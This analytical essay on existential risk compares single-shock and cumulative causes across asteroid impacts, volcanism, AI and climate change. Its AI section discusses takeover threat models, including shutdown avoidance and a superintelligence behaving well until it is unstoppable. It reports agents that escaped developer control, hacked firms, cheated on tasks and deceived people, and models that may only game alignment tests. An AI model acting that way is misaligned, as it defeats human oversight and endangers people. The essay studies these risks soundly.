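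But several of these events may have had the same cause. In Siberia, molten rock spread sideways through thick layers of limestone, salt and organic-rich shale, and baked huge amounts of gas out of them. The resulting warming could have slowed ocean currents and reduced the oxygen in the water. If so, the end-Permian extinction was a cascade from one source, and a single blow may have been enough to cause it, even though it lasted tens of thousands of years. *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* also uses geology to explain why the Indian eruptions did less harm. Most of the Deccan magma rose quickly through narrow cracks, and the rock beneath the largest eruptions was granite, which had little gas to give off.

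One argument for a volcanic cause is that four of the five great mass extinctions roughly coincide with floods of lava, while only one coincides with a major impact (EARTH Magazine, *Impact or eruptions*). Yet Mittal et al. (2022) note that some floods of lava caused no mass extinction. The pattern shows that eruptions can be deadly, but not that they killed the dinosaurs.

The same objection applies to asteroids. *Reassessing the contribution of the Deccan Traps volcanism* notes that other large impacts seem to have caused no extinctions, and calls this a serious challenge to the impact theory. The Popigai crater in Siberia, about 36 million years old, and the Manicouagan crater in Canada, about 215 million years old, are both close to 100 kilometres wide, and neither impact caused a mass extinction. But Chicxulub is nearly twice as wide, which implies roughly ten times as much energy. The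 smaller impacts therefore don't show that Chicxulub needed a second cause to produce a mass extinction, especially if the asteroid also hit unusually dangerous rock.

### Did the asteroid need help?

The evidence now favours the view that the impact was enough to cause the extinction by itself. Its timing matches the extinction, and it explains why species died out on land and at sea together. In simulations, it also does enormous damage to a world that was not already weakened. The idea that volcanoes caused most of the extinctions is the weakest of the alternatives, because few species died out during the eruptions before the impact.

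The possibility that the asteroid struck a weakened world is harder to dismiss, partly because the answer depends on which outcome we want to explain. The asteroid alone might have killed off the dinosaurs, while fragile food webs raised the total loss from, say, 65% of species to 75%. Their extinction would then be a one-hit catastrophe, even though the total loss had more than one cause. Better dates for the Deccan gases, or well-dated fossils from outside North America, could still change this assessment.

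Beard, Holt and Upchurch are therefore right about how the damage spread, but probably wrong that the asteroid was only one cause among several. Their warning that people depend on fragile global systems may still be correct, but it needs other evidence.

### What the loss of 75% of species means for people

Survival was far from random, so the figure does not mean that humanity would have a 75% chance of dying out in a similar impact. In the plankton simulation, the survivors were small and needed little energy, and many of the plankton that survived the real impact could feed in more than one way. On land, hardly any animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived, apart from some cold-blooded ones such as crocodiles. Based only on our size and how much food we need, we would expect humans to do badly.

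The figure also understates how many individual animals died. A species can survive the loss of 99% of its members, so many of the surviving species must have lost most of theirs. A comparable loss of human life would far exceed the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, even if humanity survived.

Unlike the dinosaurs, people can store grain, so they would face a different problem. A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day, or roughly 220 kilograms of grain a year. The world's grain stocks would feed everyone for only about six months, so billions could starve. But a single cargo ship with 60,000 tonnes of grain could feed about 27,000 people for ten years, many times the 100 to 1,000 people that Rodriguez thinks would be enough to repopulate the Earth. Survival would still be very difficult. They would also need vitamins, fuel and shelter, and would have to keep the grain from everyone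 else. Then they would have to farm in a cold climate, since temperatures in the plankton model took about 30 years to recover.

Beard, Holt and Upchurch are less reassured by human adaptability. Mass extinctions tend to spare generalists, and humans live in almost every habitat on Earth, but they owe most of that flexibility to technology. Technology takes so much knowledge to use and maintain that each person has become a specialist. A power engineer may be unable to survive without farmers, like a predator that has lost its only prey.

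We can learn from fossils how long the darkness lasted and what it did to plants and plankton, but not whether a few thousand people could survive it. That depends on food stores, tools and cooperation, which have no counterpart in the fossil record. No Cretaceous species divided its work among millions of strangers or could teach its members a new way to live.

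## AI as a single blow or as accumulating damage

No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, and perhaps none ever will, so the debate over whether AI would cause one through a single event or through accumulating damage relies mostly on arguments and scenarios. Present systems provide evidence about some of the early steps in these scenarios but almost no evidence about the last ones.

### Two hypotheses

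In what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence (an AI system more capable than people) causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, which she proposed in 2024 and revised in 2025, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

The usual illustration of the decisive hypothesis is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The example depends on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not limit what its goals could be, so a brilliant system might have a foolish goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as getting resources and not being switched off. The paperclip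 maximiser might therefore kill people to stop them from turning it off, even if it did not hate them.

Kasirzadeh thinks the two hypotheses differ in how the damage spreads. A superintelligence could reach nearly every part of the economy, and each computer it took over would make it better at taking over the next. She sees nothing that would limit such a system the way scarce prey limits the number of predators. In the accumulative case, many separate AI systems each damage some part of society, and the problems then make each other worse. Society may partly recover several times, but each recovery is harder than the last.

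An AI takeover that would succeed even in a healthy world is a one-hit catastrophe, although it would work through many systems. The accumulative hypothesis describes a slow decline that ends in a last straw.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants advise people on most decisions and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

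By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. World trade has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technologies and currencies. Automated trading programs react to one another so quickly that small errors can set off market crashes.

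Politics has deteriorated too. Propaganda tailored to each person exploits their existing prejudices, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fakes. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments watch them more closely. Many people stop saying what they think. The economic and political problems worsen each other, since governments decide which AI research to fund and the companies that profit oppose the taxes that would pay for a basic income.

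Military and security threats grow at the same time. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids and communication networks. Small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. The rival blocs wage economic war with automated sanctions and digital blockades.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of each other and of their governments to cooperate, and errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

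The name is slightly misleading, because most of these harms build up over years and only the cyberattack is a sudden shock. The cyberattack is also much larger than the "modest perturbation" that Kasirzadeh describes elsewhere in her paper. A blackout on three continents would be a disaster in any year, and it would be a last straw only if a healthier world could have restored the power and recovered. The scenario doesn't include that comparison, so it can't show that the catastrophe depended on the accumulated damage.

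### Which steps have evidence behind them?

Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a thought experiment, not a forecast. Some parts extrapolate from real events, and others are invented.

| Step in the scenario | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads convincing fakes and propaganda | Research on existing systems | Evidence that public debate would break down |
| Surveillance weakens democracies | Spyware used against opponents in Greece and civil society groups in Poland | Evidence that most democracies would go the same way |
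| AI helps people make biological weapons | A company's test of whether drug-discovery software could design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX | Evidence that small laboratories could make and spread a deadly pathogen |
| Errors spread between automated systems | Past trading failures and blackouts | Evidence that they would spread through all of society |
| Mass unemployment and a divided world economy | Economic research on automation | Any basis for the specific figures for 2040 |
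| The grid attack leads to large wars | The story itself | An argument that war would follow |
| Nobody ever recovers | The close connections of the modern world | A reason why survivors could not rebuild |

The evidence for the scenario is weakest at the step from severe to permanent damage. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but it is poor evidence that such disruption lasts, because the world economy was growing again by 2021. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Rodriguez's work for the judgement that a collapse without recovery is extremely unlikely. But Rodriguez's estimates leave out later disasters, which are an important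 part of Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that real societies are complicated, so researchers should monitor the harms together and look for signs that a threshold is near. She accepts that they still need ways to identify the thresholds, map the feedback and estimate the probabilities. That complexity is a good reason to study the interactions, but warning signals often fail even for lakes and beehives, which are much simpler than societies.

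She concludes that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but it leaves open how plausible either is. The scenario as written is also less likely than the accumulative hypothesis, since society could decline in many other ways.

### Losing control of a world that still works

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slow route to existential catastrophe in which society never breaks down. The economy might grow faster than ever while people lose their influence over it, and no final shock is needed.

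Their argument starts with two reasons why institutions serve people. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. Kulveit and colleagues think the second matters more than we realise, because we have never seen a world without that need. If AI systems did these things better and more cheaply, institutions could prosper without looking after people.

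In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Businesses make what people want largely because people earn wages to spend. If AI replaced most workers, this incentive would weaken. Wages might not fall early enough to give much warning. In one simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

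Governments could change in a similar way. States funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and their citizens often have less say. The same might happen in a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

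Culture has had its own safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology whatever happened to its believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which became news stories and then training data for later models. Even AI models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

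"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose that people receive all the income at the start, and that the economy then grows by 20% a year while their total income grows by 3% (both rates are invented). After 30 years their income is 2.4 times as large, but the economy is 237 times as large, so their share has fallen to about 1%. If AI businesses bidding for the same resources pushed the price of land, energy or food to more than 2.4 times its starting level, people could afford less of it than at the start.

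Kulveit and colleagues question whether a healthy institution would correct a failing one. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Solving the economic problem this way would mean relying more on the political system just as it was becoming less responsive.

When AI causes a catastrophe by replacing people, most of the harm has a common cause, but the catastrophe could still count as either one blow or several. If people's loss of economic power would have been enough to damage politics and culture too, the catastrophe was a single slow blow. It was several blows if a strong state or culture could have withstood that loss, but AI weakened those as well.

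### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would make it hard for people to stop their influence from shrinking, even if they noticed it happening. A company that insisted on human managers might lose customers to one that didn't, and a country that limited AI might fall behind its rivals. Companies made rich by AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. These are good reasons to expect pressure, but the paper doesn't estimate how strong it would be or how often governments would resist it.

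People might also keep their power by owning the machines. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, replied that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a useful precedent for relative disempowerment but a much weaker one for absolute disempowerment, since the aristocrats could still feed themselves and the power they lost went to other people.

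A more difficult objection is that AI systems might help people resist. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, the advisers could warn people what was happening and help them negotiate an agreement to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AI systems loyal would not be enough, because each could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. Yet one remedy they propose is AI delegates that would represent people's interests. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether good advice would be enough to overcome competition, since people often fail to act together even when they understand a problem well.

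Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to its extinction. That figure is Critch's personal judgement, and the paper gives no probability of its own.

### Why one blow might be enough

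Unlike an asteroid, a hostile superintelligence could respond to every defence people build. It could behave well until people had no way to stop it, make copies of itself, and search for any survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worry about intelligent attackers for the same reason. A superintelligence would not need society to decline first. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, it would have a motive to disable human resistance whatever its final goal.

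The good behaviour of today's AI systems offers only limited reassurance. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned, meaning that they broadly behave as people want, but he remains very worried about future ones. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a more powerful system would try to take control. Companies publish alignment test results, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. If the first system capable of a takeover attempted one, people might have no chance to learn from the mistake.

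Some AI systems have already escaped their developers' control on a small scale. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026) describes a series of incidents that began inside OpenAI in May 2026. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, got onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an agent deceived people to get what it needed. Yudkowsky and Soares, leading advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, see these events as support for that view.

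The incidents show that agents can cooperate, gain access to outside systems and act against their developers' wishes without anyone telling them to. But people found the agents and shut them down, and nobody lost control of anything essential to civilisation. A takeover would require agents that could survive a determined effort to remove them, and that could run or replace the power stations and factories they depended on. The decisive hypothesis assumes that a superintelligence could do this, which is reasonable for a system with unlimited ability, but no one knows how much ability would be enough.

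### From disruption to a permanent loss

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people too often take evidence for one step towards catastrophe as evidence for all of them. They distinguish three permanent endpoints: extinction, a collapse that the survivors can never reverse, and disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but have no realistic way to regain control.

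They break the path through a catastrophe into six steps, each of which needs its own argument: a dangerous AI process has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what matters, and the loss becomes permanent.

How much this breakdown lowers the risk depends on the kind of AI. If each of six steps has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of completing them all is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 53%. An accident that got past one obstacle might well be stopped by the next, but a superintelligence that defeated the first few defences would probably have a good chance against the others. People who accept the same six steps can therefore reach very different estimates of the risk.

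The Sienickis also separate the risk that passes through a catastrophe from the risk that doesn't. In simplified notation, the total probability of a permanent endpoint is

p = c × (1 − Q) + n

Here c is now the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Q is the chance that humanity then avoids all three endpoints, and n is the chance of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe. The source gives no numbers, but suppose, as an invented example, that c is 10%, Q is 99% and n is 0.5%. The total chance of reaching an endpoint is then 10% × 1% + 0.5%, or 0.6%. Doubling c would raise the total only to 0.7%, while lowering Q to 95% instead would raise it to 1%. Showing that AI could cause terrible disruption therefore does little to establish an existential risk unless there is also reason to doubt that people would recover.

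The MISTER scenario has a serious problem because nothing in it keeps the survivors from repairing the grid after the blackouts and wars, even if repairs take a century. If they had not recovered by a certain date, that would not prove that recovery was impossible. To make the collapse permanent, the scenario would need something more, such as exhausted resources, further disasters or a regime that prevented rebuilding.

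The Sienickis' demand applies to gradual disempowerment too. People delegate decisions all the time and take them back when they are unhappy with the results. The loss of influence would become permanent only if it destroyed the means of reversing it, including the institutions through which people could replace the machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen because people without economic value, political influence or the ability to revolt would have little left to bargain with. Their explanation is incomplete, but better than anything in the MISTER scenario.

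The permanence of a catastrophe is easiest to explain when the catastrophe is an AI takeover. A superintelligence that controlled the world would have a reason to prevent people from regaining power, and it would not grow old or die. The difficulty for the decisive hypothesis is showing that the takeover would happen at all.

### What tests and reviews found in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers from the models the company had in mid-July. It argues that these models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that had gone unnoticed. If a model did have it, the company considered it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

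METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

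Safety that depends on limited ability will not last if ability keeps growing, and AI systems that do AI research could speed up that growth. In November, a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe in this area too, but found it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

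Both reviews concern one company's models at one moment. They are modest evidence against an imminent takeover by those models, but they also give reasons not to assume the same of stronger ones. Neither shows how a misaligned model would bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) bears more on the accumulative hypothesis, because it examines harm that arises when AI systems work together. The researchers asked AI agents to write a program that would decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. They could not achieve both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The program had to treat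 at least 27 patients to meet the first goal, but the budget would cover only 14.

The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs caught on average 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, about five with another and about one with the last. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's results on one task were a poor guide to its results on another.

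Much of the gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each agent focused on its own part, and fewer checked whether the finished program was safe. When agents noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. Letting agents chat as a group or review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what the whole system had to achieve.

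These experiments support an important part of the accumulative hypothesis, the claim that AI systems which behave well separately can do harm together. They are very far from showing a route to existential catastrophe. The sepsis patients were records in a test, the researchers deliberately made the goals incompatible, and a simple change in organisation largely solved the problem. Nothing in the experiments accumulated over years, spread through society or became impossible to reverse. Such results could justify a somewhat higher estimate of c in the formula above, but they provide almost no evidence about Q.

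### Do the routes compete or combine?

A fast catastrophe can prevent a slow one by happening first. Suppose that gradual disempowerment would take 50 years to become irreversible, and that the chance of a sudden AI takeover is 3% a year. The chance that the takeover comes first is then 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. If the yearly chance is only 0.1%, it is 5%. Someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks it would be hostile can therefore reasonably worry less about gradual disempowerment, while still accepting that it could happen.

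But the yearly chance of a takeover might rise as people came to depend more on AI. People who had handed over their power grids, armies and banks to AI systems would have given a hostile system much of what it needed. They might also have forgotten how to run these things themselves. If the chance rose steadily from 0.1% a year to 3% a year over 50 years, the chance of a takeover in that time would be about 54%. These yearly rates are invented, but they show how gradual disempowerment could cause most of the risk of a sudden takeover.

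The Sienickis mention several such links. Competition between companies may weaken safeguards, dependence on AI may leave people with fewer ways to intervene, and a catastrophe may speed up the loss of human control. Grey and Segerie likewise expect most real dangers from AI to combine several causes. For example, pressure to release products quickly could lead a company to use a system before anyone has found its faults.

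An AI takeover helped by a society's dependence on AI involves at least two hits if AI had already left the society's institutions unable to overrule machines and the takeover would have failed without that damage. If the society was working normally and happened to rely on AI, that reliance was an ordinary vulnerability and the takeover was a single hit.

The two slow routes, however, partly work against each other. Gradual disempowerment requires an economy that keeps building data centres and replacing workers, but the MISTER scenario ends with that economy in ruins. Its blackouts would also cut power to many of the AI systems that had caused the damage. A society heading for collapse might therefore break down before it had handed control to AI, and the survivors would face hunger and war but fewer AI systems. Collapse could help a takeover only if some AI systems still had power and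 the warring survivors still wanted their help.

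## Where risk research should look

Most researchers who study existential risk specialise in one hazard, such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war, and governments tend to divide the work similarly. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, found that most rules for preventing catastrophes cover one hazard or class of hazards. Weaknesses that could leave societies exposed to several hazards get less systematic treatment. Some hazards also get far more attention than others. According to *What could go wrong?*, a survey of published lists of catastrophes, one search of UN documents found that nuclear war accounted for 69% of explicit mentions of existential risk.

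Specialists in one hazard can study a single overwhelming event well, but they may miss a catastrophe with several causes if each assumes that the rest of the world is working normally.

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues proposed asking three questions about any possible disaster. Which critical system (one that people depend on to survive as they do now) would it damage? How would the damage spread around the world? Why would people fail to prevent or limit it?

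The critical systems include the climate, the cells of the body, farming and electricity. Damage can spread naturally, as dust does in the atmosphere, or through human networks such as airlines. It can also copy itself, as viruses and computer worms do. The failures range from one person's poor judgement to the lack of an agreement between countries.

### One eruption, studied in two ways

Suppose that a volcano erupts on the scale of Tambora, the Indonesian volcano whose eruption in 1815 chilled much of the world.

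| | Research by hazard | Research by system, spread and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How often do volcanoes erupt on this scale, and where? | What would people lose, and why could they not replace it? |
| Typical answer | About once in six centuries, at one of a known set of volcanoes | Harvests would fail under a dimmed sky, and most countries have too little food in store |
| Measures it suggests | Monitoring, warnings and evacuation | Food stocks, hardy crops and agreements to keep trading |
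| What it can miss | Hunger in distant countries | How likely the eruption is, and how much warning people would get |

A volcanologist can save people who live near the volcano, but nobody can stop the eruption. The second approach gives people more to do, because they can prepare for a failed harvest. It also makes clear that an asteroid strike or a nuclear war could block the sun in much the same way as an eruption. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest studying all three together and considering ways to produce food without sunlight, which would help after any of them.

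The two approaches also explain a disagreement over numbers. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) puts the chance of an eruption this large at 1 in 6 per century, and estimates that it could leave between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people short of food. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Sundaram and Mani report the complaint that figures as low as Ord's lead governments to neglect volcanoes. But the first figure is the chance of an eruption, while Ord's is the chance that an eruption causes an existential catastrophe. Even if both figures referred to the same eruptions, they would be compatible if about 1 in 1,700 such eruptions ended humanity's future. Volcanologists can check the 1 in 6, but researchers would have to study food, trade and government to check the 1 in 1,700.

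For other disasters, the third question matters most. A pandemic might start because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory released a virus by accident. The virus could spread the same way and damage the same systems in both cases, but inspecting laboratories would prevent only the second. Avin and colleagues did not produce a full table of such failures because there would be too many cases. Their scheme's seven levels of critical system, three main ways of spreading and four levels of failure already make 84 combinations.

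They also warn that a measure does not deserve priority just because it works against several hazards. Ord's estimates for the next century are 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. Emergency food might help against all three, but nuclear war makes up 91% of their combined risk, so the food's value would depend almost entirely on how well it worked after a nuclear war.

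### Where the weaknesses come from

Arnscheidt and colleagues divide catastrophic risk into hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process by which a shock does much more harm than its direct damage. A latent risk is a danger that people create now but that becomes active only under other conditions. In the eruption example, the world's reliance on a few grains is a vulnerability, and a wave of export bans would be amplification. The shortage of easily mined coal is a latent risk, because it would matter only if society collapsed and people had to rebuild.

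In their framework, the world becomes more vulnerable because of three trends: closer connections, less variety, and growing dependence on technology that no one person fully understands. One example of closer connections is air travel, with twice as many airline passengers in 2019 as in 2000. A company that cuts its spare stock saves money at once, while other people bear much of the added risk. If this explanation is right, repairing one weakness at a time will not be enough, because businesses and governments will keep creating new ones until their incentives change.

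Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that talk of a "global system" can hide who is responsible. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and 78 corporate and state fossil fuel producers account for over 70% of all carbon dioxide emissions to date. Where so few organisations create a hazard, regulating them may be easier than strengthening everything the hazard could damage.

Stauffer and colleagues tried to find out which hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. Their briefing, which the UN disaster office published with a co-author from the International Science Council, started from an official list of 302 hazards. They surveyed specialists, used 254 responses and selected ten hazards:

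- volcanic gases
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- failures of infrastructure
- attacks through internet-connected devices
- international war
- environmental damage from war

The respondents also named climate change and AI, which were missing from the official list.

The researchers then looked for features that dangerous hazards share, such as rapid growth, spread across borders and the power to overwhelm emergency services. A government could prepare for these features even if it did not know which hazard would come next. It could also look for actions that would stop a disaster from growing, which the researchers call "circuit-breaker" actions.

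The list itself is less useful, because it ranks hazards by the share of respondents who thought each could escalate. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international war thought it could, compared with 38 of 77 for flash floods. Agreement that a hazard can escalate is weak evidence of how severe it would become. The list omits asteroids and includes algal blooms, which poison seafood and kill fish but have no obvious way to kill 10% of humanity.

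### Simple models and complex ones

Members of the effective altruism movement, who use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, fund much of the research on existential risk. In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Futerman argued that they rely too heavily on a "simple" approach of listing the main hazards, estimating how likely each is to end humanity, and working on the worst. A "complex" approach starts from the connections between systems and assumes that nobody can foresee most of the paths to disaster.

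As evidence of neglect, Futerman described a research programme in Cambridge that sorted its fellows into AI, climate change, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and "misc", and a conference app that had categories for several hazards but none for vulnerability or systemic risk. These labels are weak evidence, since a biosecurity fellow may well study how hospitals get their supplies. One commenter on the talk pointed out that government departments are also organised by hazard, so officials may find it easier to use research organised the same way.

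Futerman compared the simple approach to Newtonian physics, which is incomplete but makes progress easier, and was not asking anyone to abandon it. The talk's main request was that funders support both kinds of work, including projects they expect to fail.

Ord replied that he completely agreed about the value of having both. But his rule is to start with a simple model and add complexity only to fix a clear fault, which puts the burden of proof on people who prefer complex models. He said he was happy to wait until they could point to important results. He also warned of overfitting, in which a model has so many adjustable parts that it matches past events closely but predicts new ones badly.

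Another commenter cited Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's research on how well island nations would withstand various catastrophes. New Zealand produces plenty of food, which makes it a promising refuge after a nuclear war. But the food travels by road, and the country has closed its only oil refinery. If fuel imports stopped, people in the cities might go hungry while food rotted on the farms. The commenter doubted that a simple model would have revealed this weakness, and thought the government could act on it.

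This is a good example of the value of starting from a system, since a specialist in nuclear weapons would have little reason to look at New Zealand's lorries. It does not require complicated mathematics, though. Anyone who listed what a loaf of bread needs on its way from the field to the shop would come to diesel. Reopening the refinery would help little in a long interruption of trade, because it had mostly processed imported crude oil. Storing diesel or making fuel from local crops might work better.

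A different commenter worried that calls for "systems thinking" could become impossible to refute, because hardly anyone denies that the world is complex. The commenter wanted a model that explained or predicted something simpler models could not. Buldyrev and colleagues come close to this in theory, since nobody could predict the abrupt collapse of two linked networks by studying either one alone. Few studies of global catastrophe have met this demand with real data.

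Futerman ended with a compromise from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who pictures risks as a network. Simple methods work well for hazards at the edge, such as a nearby stellar explosion, because they have few links to anything else. Hazards near the crowded centre, such as a war that interrupted the world's food trade, need complex methods. How to divide research money between the two depends on where most of the danger lies, which nobody knows.

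### Climate change as the test

None of the main participants in the dispute about climate change expects heat alone to kill everyone. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat* (2019), Simon Beard said this was not a credible scenario. He also criticised attempts to name a fatal temperature. Researchers had chosen four, five or six degrees of warming without clearly explaining what would happen to people. He proposed first asking what could bring down civilisation and then whether climate change could cause it.

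Beard and several colleagues did this in 2021 when they described a possible "global systems death spiral", in which damage to ecosystems reduces harvests, hunger leads to conflict, and conflict leaves governments less able to protect the ecosystems. Sundaram and Mani explain that society cannot escape such a loop once the repairs would take more energy and resources than it has. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues called for research on the worst outcomes, including collapse and extinction. In Futerman's summary of their argument, failures of food, water and the economy could reinforce each other until the whole system broke down.

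John Halstead's book-length report, *Climate change and longtermism*, reached a very different conclusion, which a summary of the report describes as a negligible existential risk. Halstead also considered indirect routes, such as climate change causing civil conflict that then leads to war between states. In its climate change problem profile, 80,000 Hours estimates the indirect contribution at about 1 in 1,000 at most, less than a tenth of its estimate for nuclear war or pandemics.

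Futerman's and Ord's estimates are closer than they first appear. Futerman guessed that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to the total risk, which includes collapses from which people might recover. Ord put the chance of a deep collapse caused by climate change at about 1%, well within that range. His estimate for an existential catastrophe is lower, at 0.1%, because he expects humanity to recover from most such collapses.

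Halstead and Futerman argued about this in the comments on the talk. Halstead expected about 2.5 °C of warming on current trends, with a 1–5% chance of 4 °C, and saw nothing in the research on 3 or 4 °C that came close to a catastrophe. Futerman replied that past changes in climate had contributed to the collapse of many societies. Halstead answered that those collapses were local, that most followed cooling, and that the link between climate and turmoil weakened as countries industrialised. Deaths from weather disasters have also fallen greatly over the past hundred years. These points are strong evidence about how well countries cope with ordinary shocks, but weaker evidence about several major harvests failing in the same year, which a closely connected world has not yet faced.

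The two sides disagree about whether researchers neglect extreme warming. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that people should study catastrophic scenarios but thought that climate reports already overemphasized them. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that the risks were neglected. Part of the disagreement is about how to count the relevant papers. Halstead pointed out that searching for papers that mention high temperatures finds few, while searching for the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, which implies 4 to 5 °C of warming by 2100, finds more. Researchers could settle this part by reading a sample of the papers.

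Halstead relied partly on economic models, which typically find that climate change would leave the world economy 1–5% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If the economy grows by 2% a year for 75 years, it becomes 4.4 times as large without climate change and 4.2 times as large after a 5% loss, so people are much richer in both cases. But this calculation assumes that growth continues, so it can't show whether climate change might end it. Futerman similarly objected that the models work best when conditions stay close to those of today. Halstead replied that some models do add up the damage from lost crops, rising seas and heat, and that it is hard to see how any hurricane could turn a 5% loss into a collapse. This reply addresses each kind of damage separately, but is less informative about their combined effects.

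**The burden of proof.** Futerman thinks ruling out a contribution to existential risk should take more evidence than showing that one is plausible. Halstead asked for a chain of events that would end in catastrophe. Neither standard works well alone. Almost any problem could plausibly contribute to a collapse, so Futerman's standard doesn't help a funder choose between problems. People applying Halstead's would have dismissed some real disasters until shortly before they happened, because few people could have described the path in advance.

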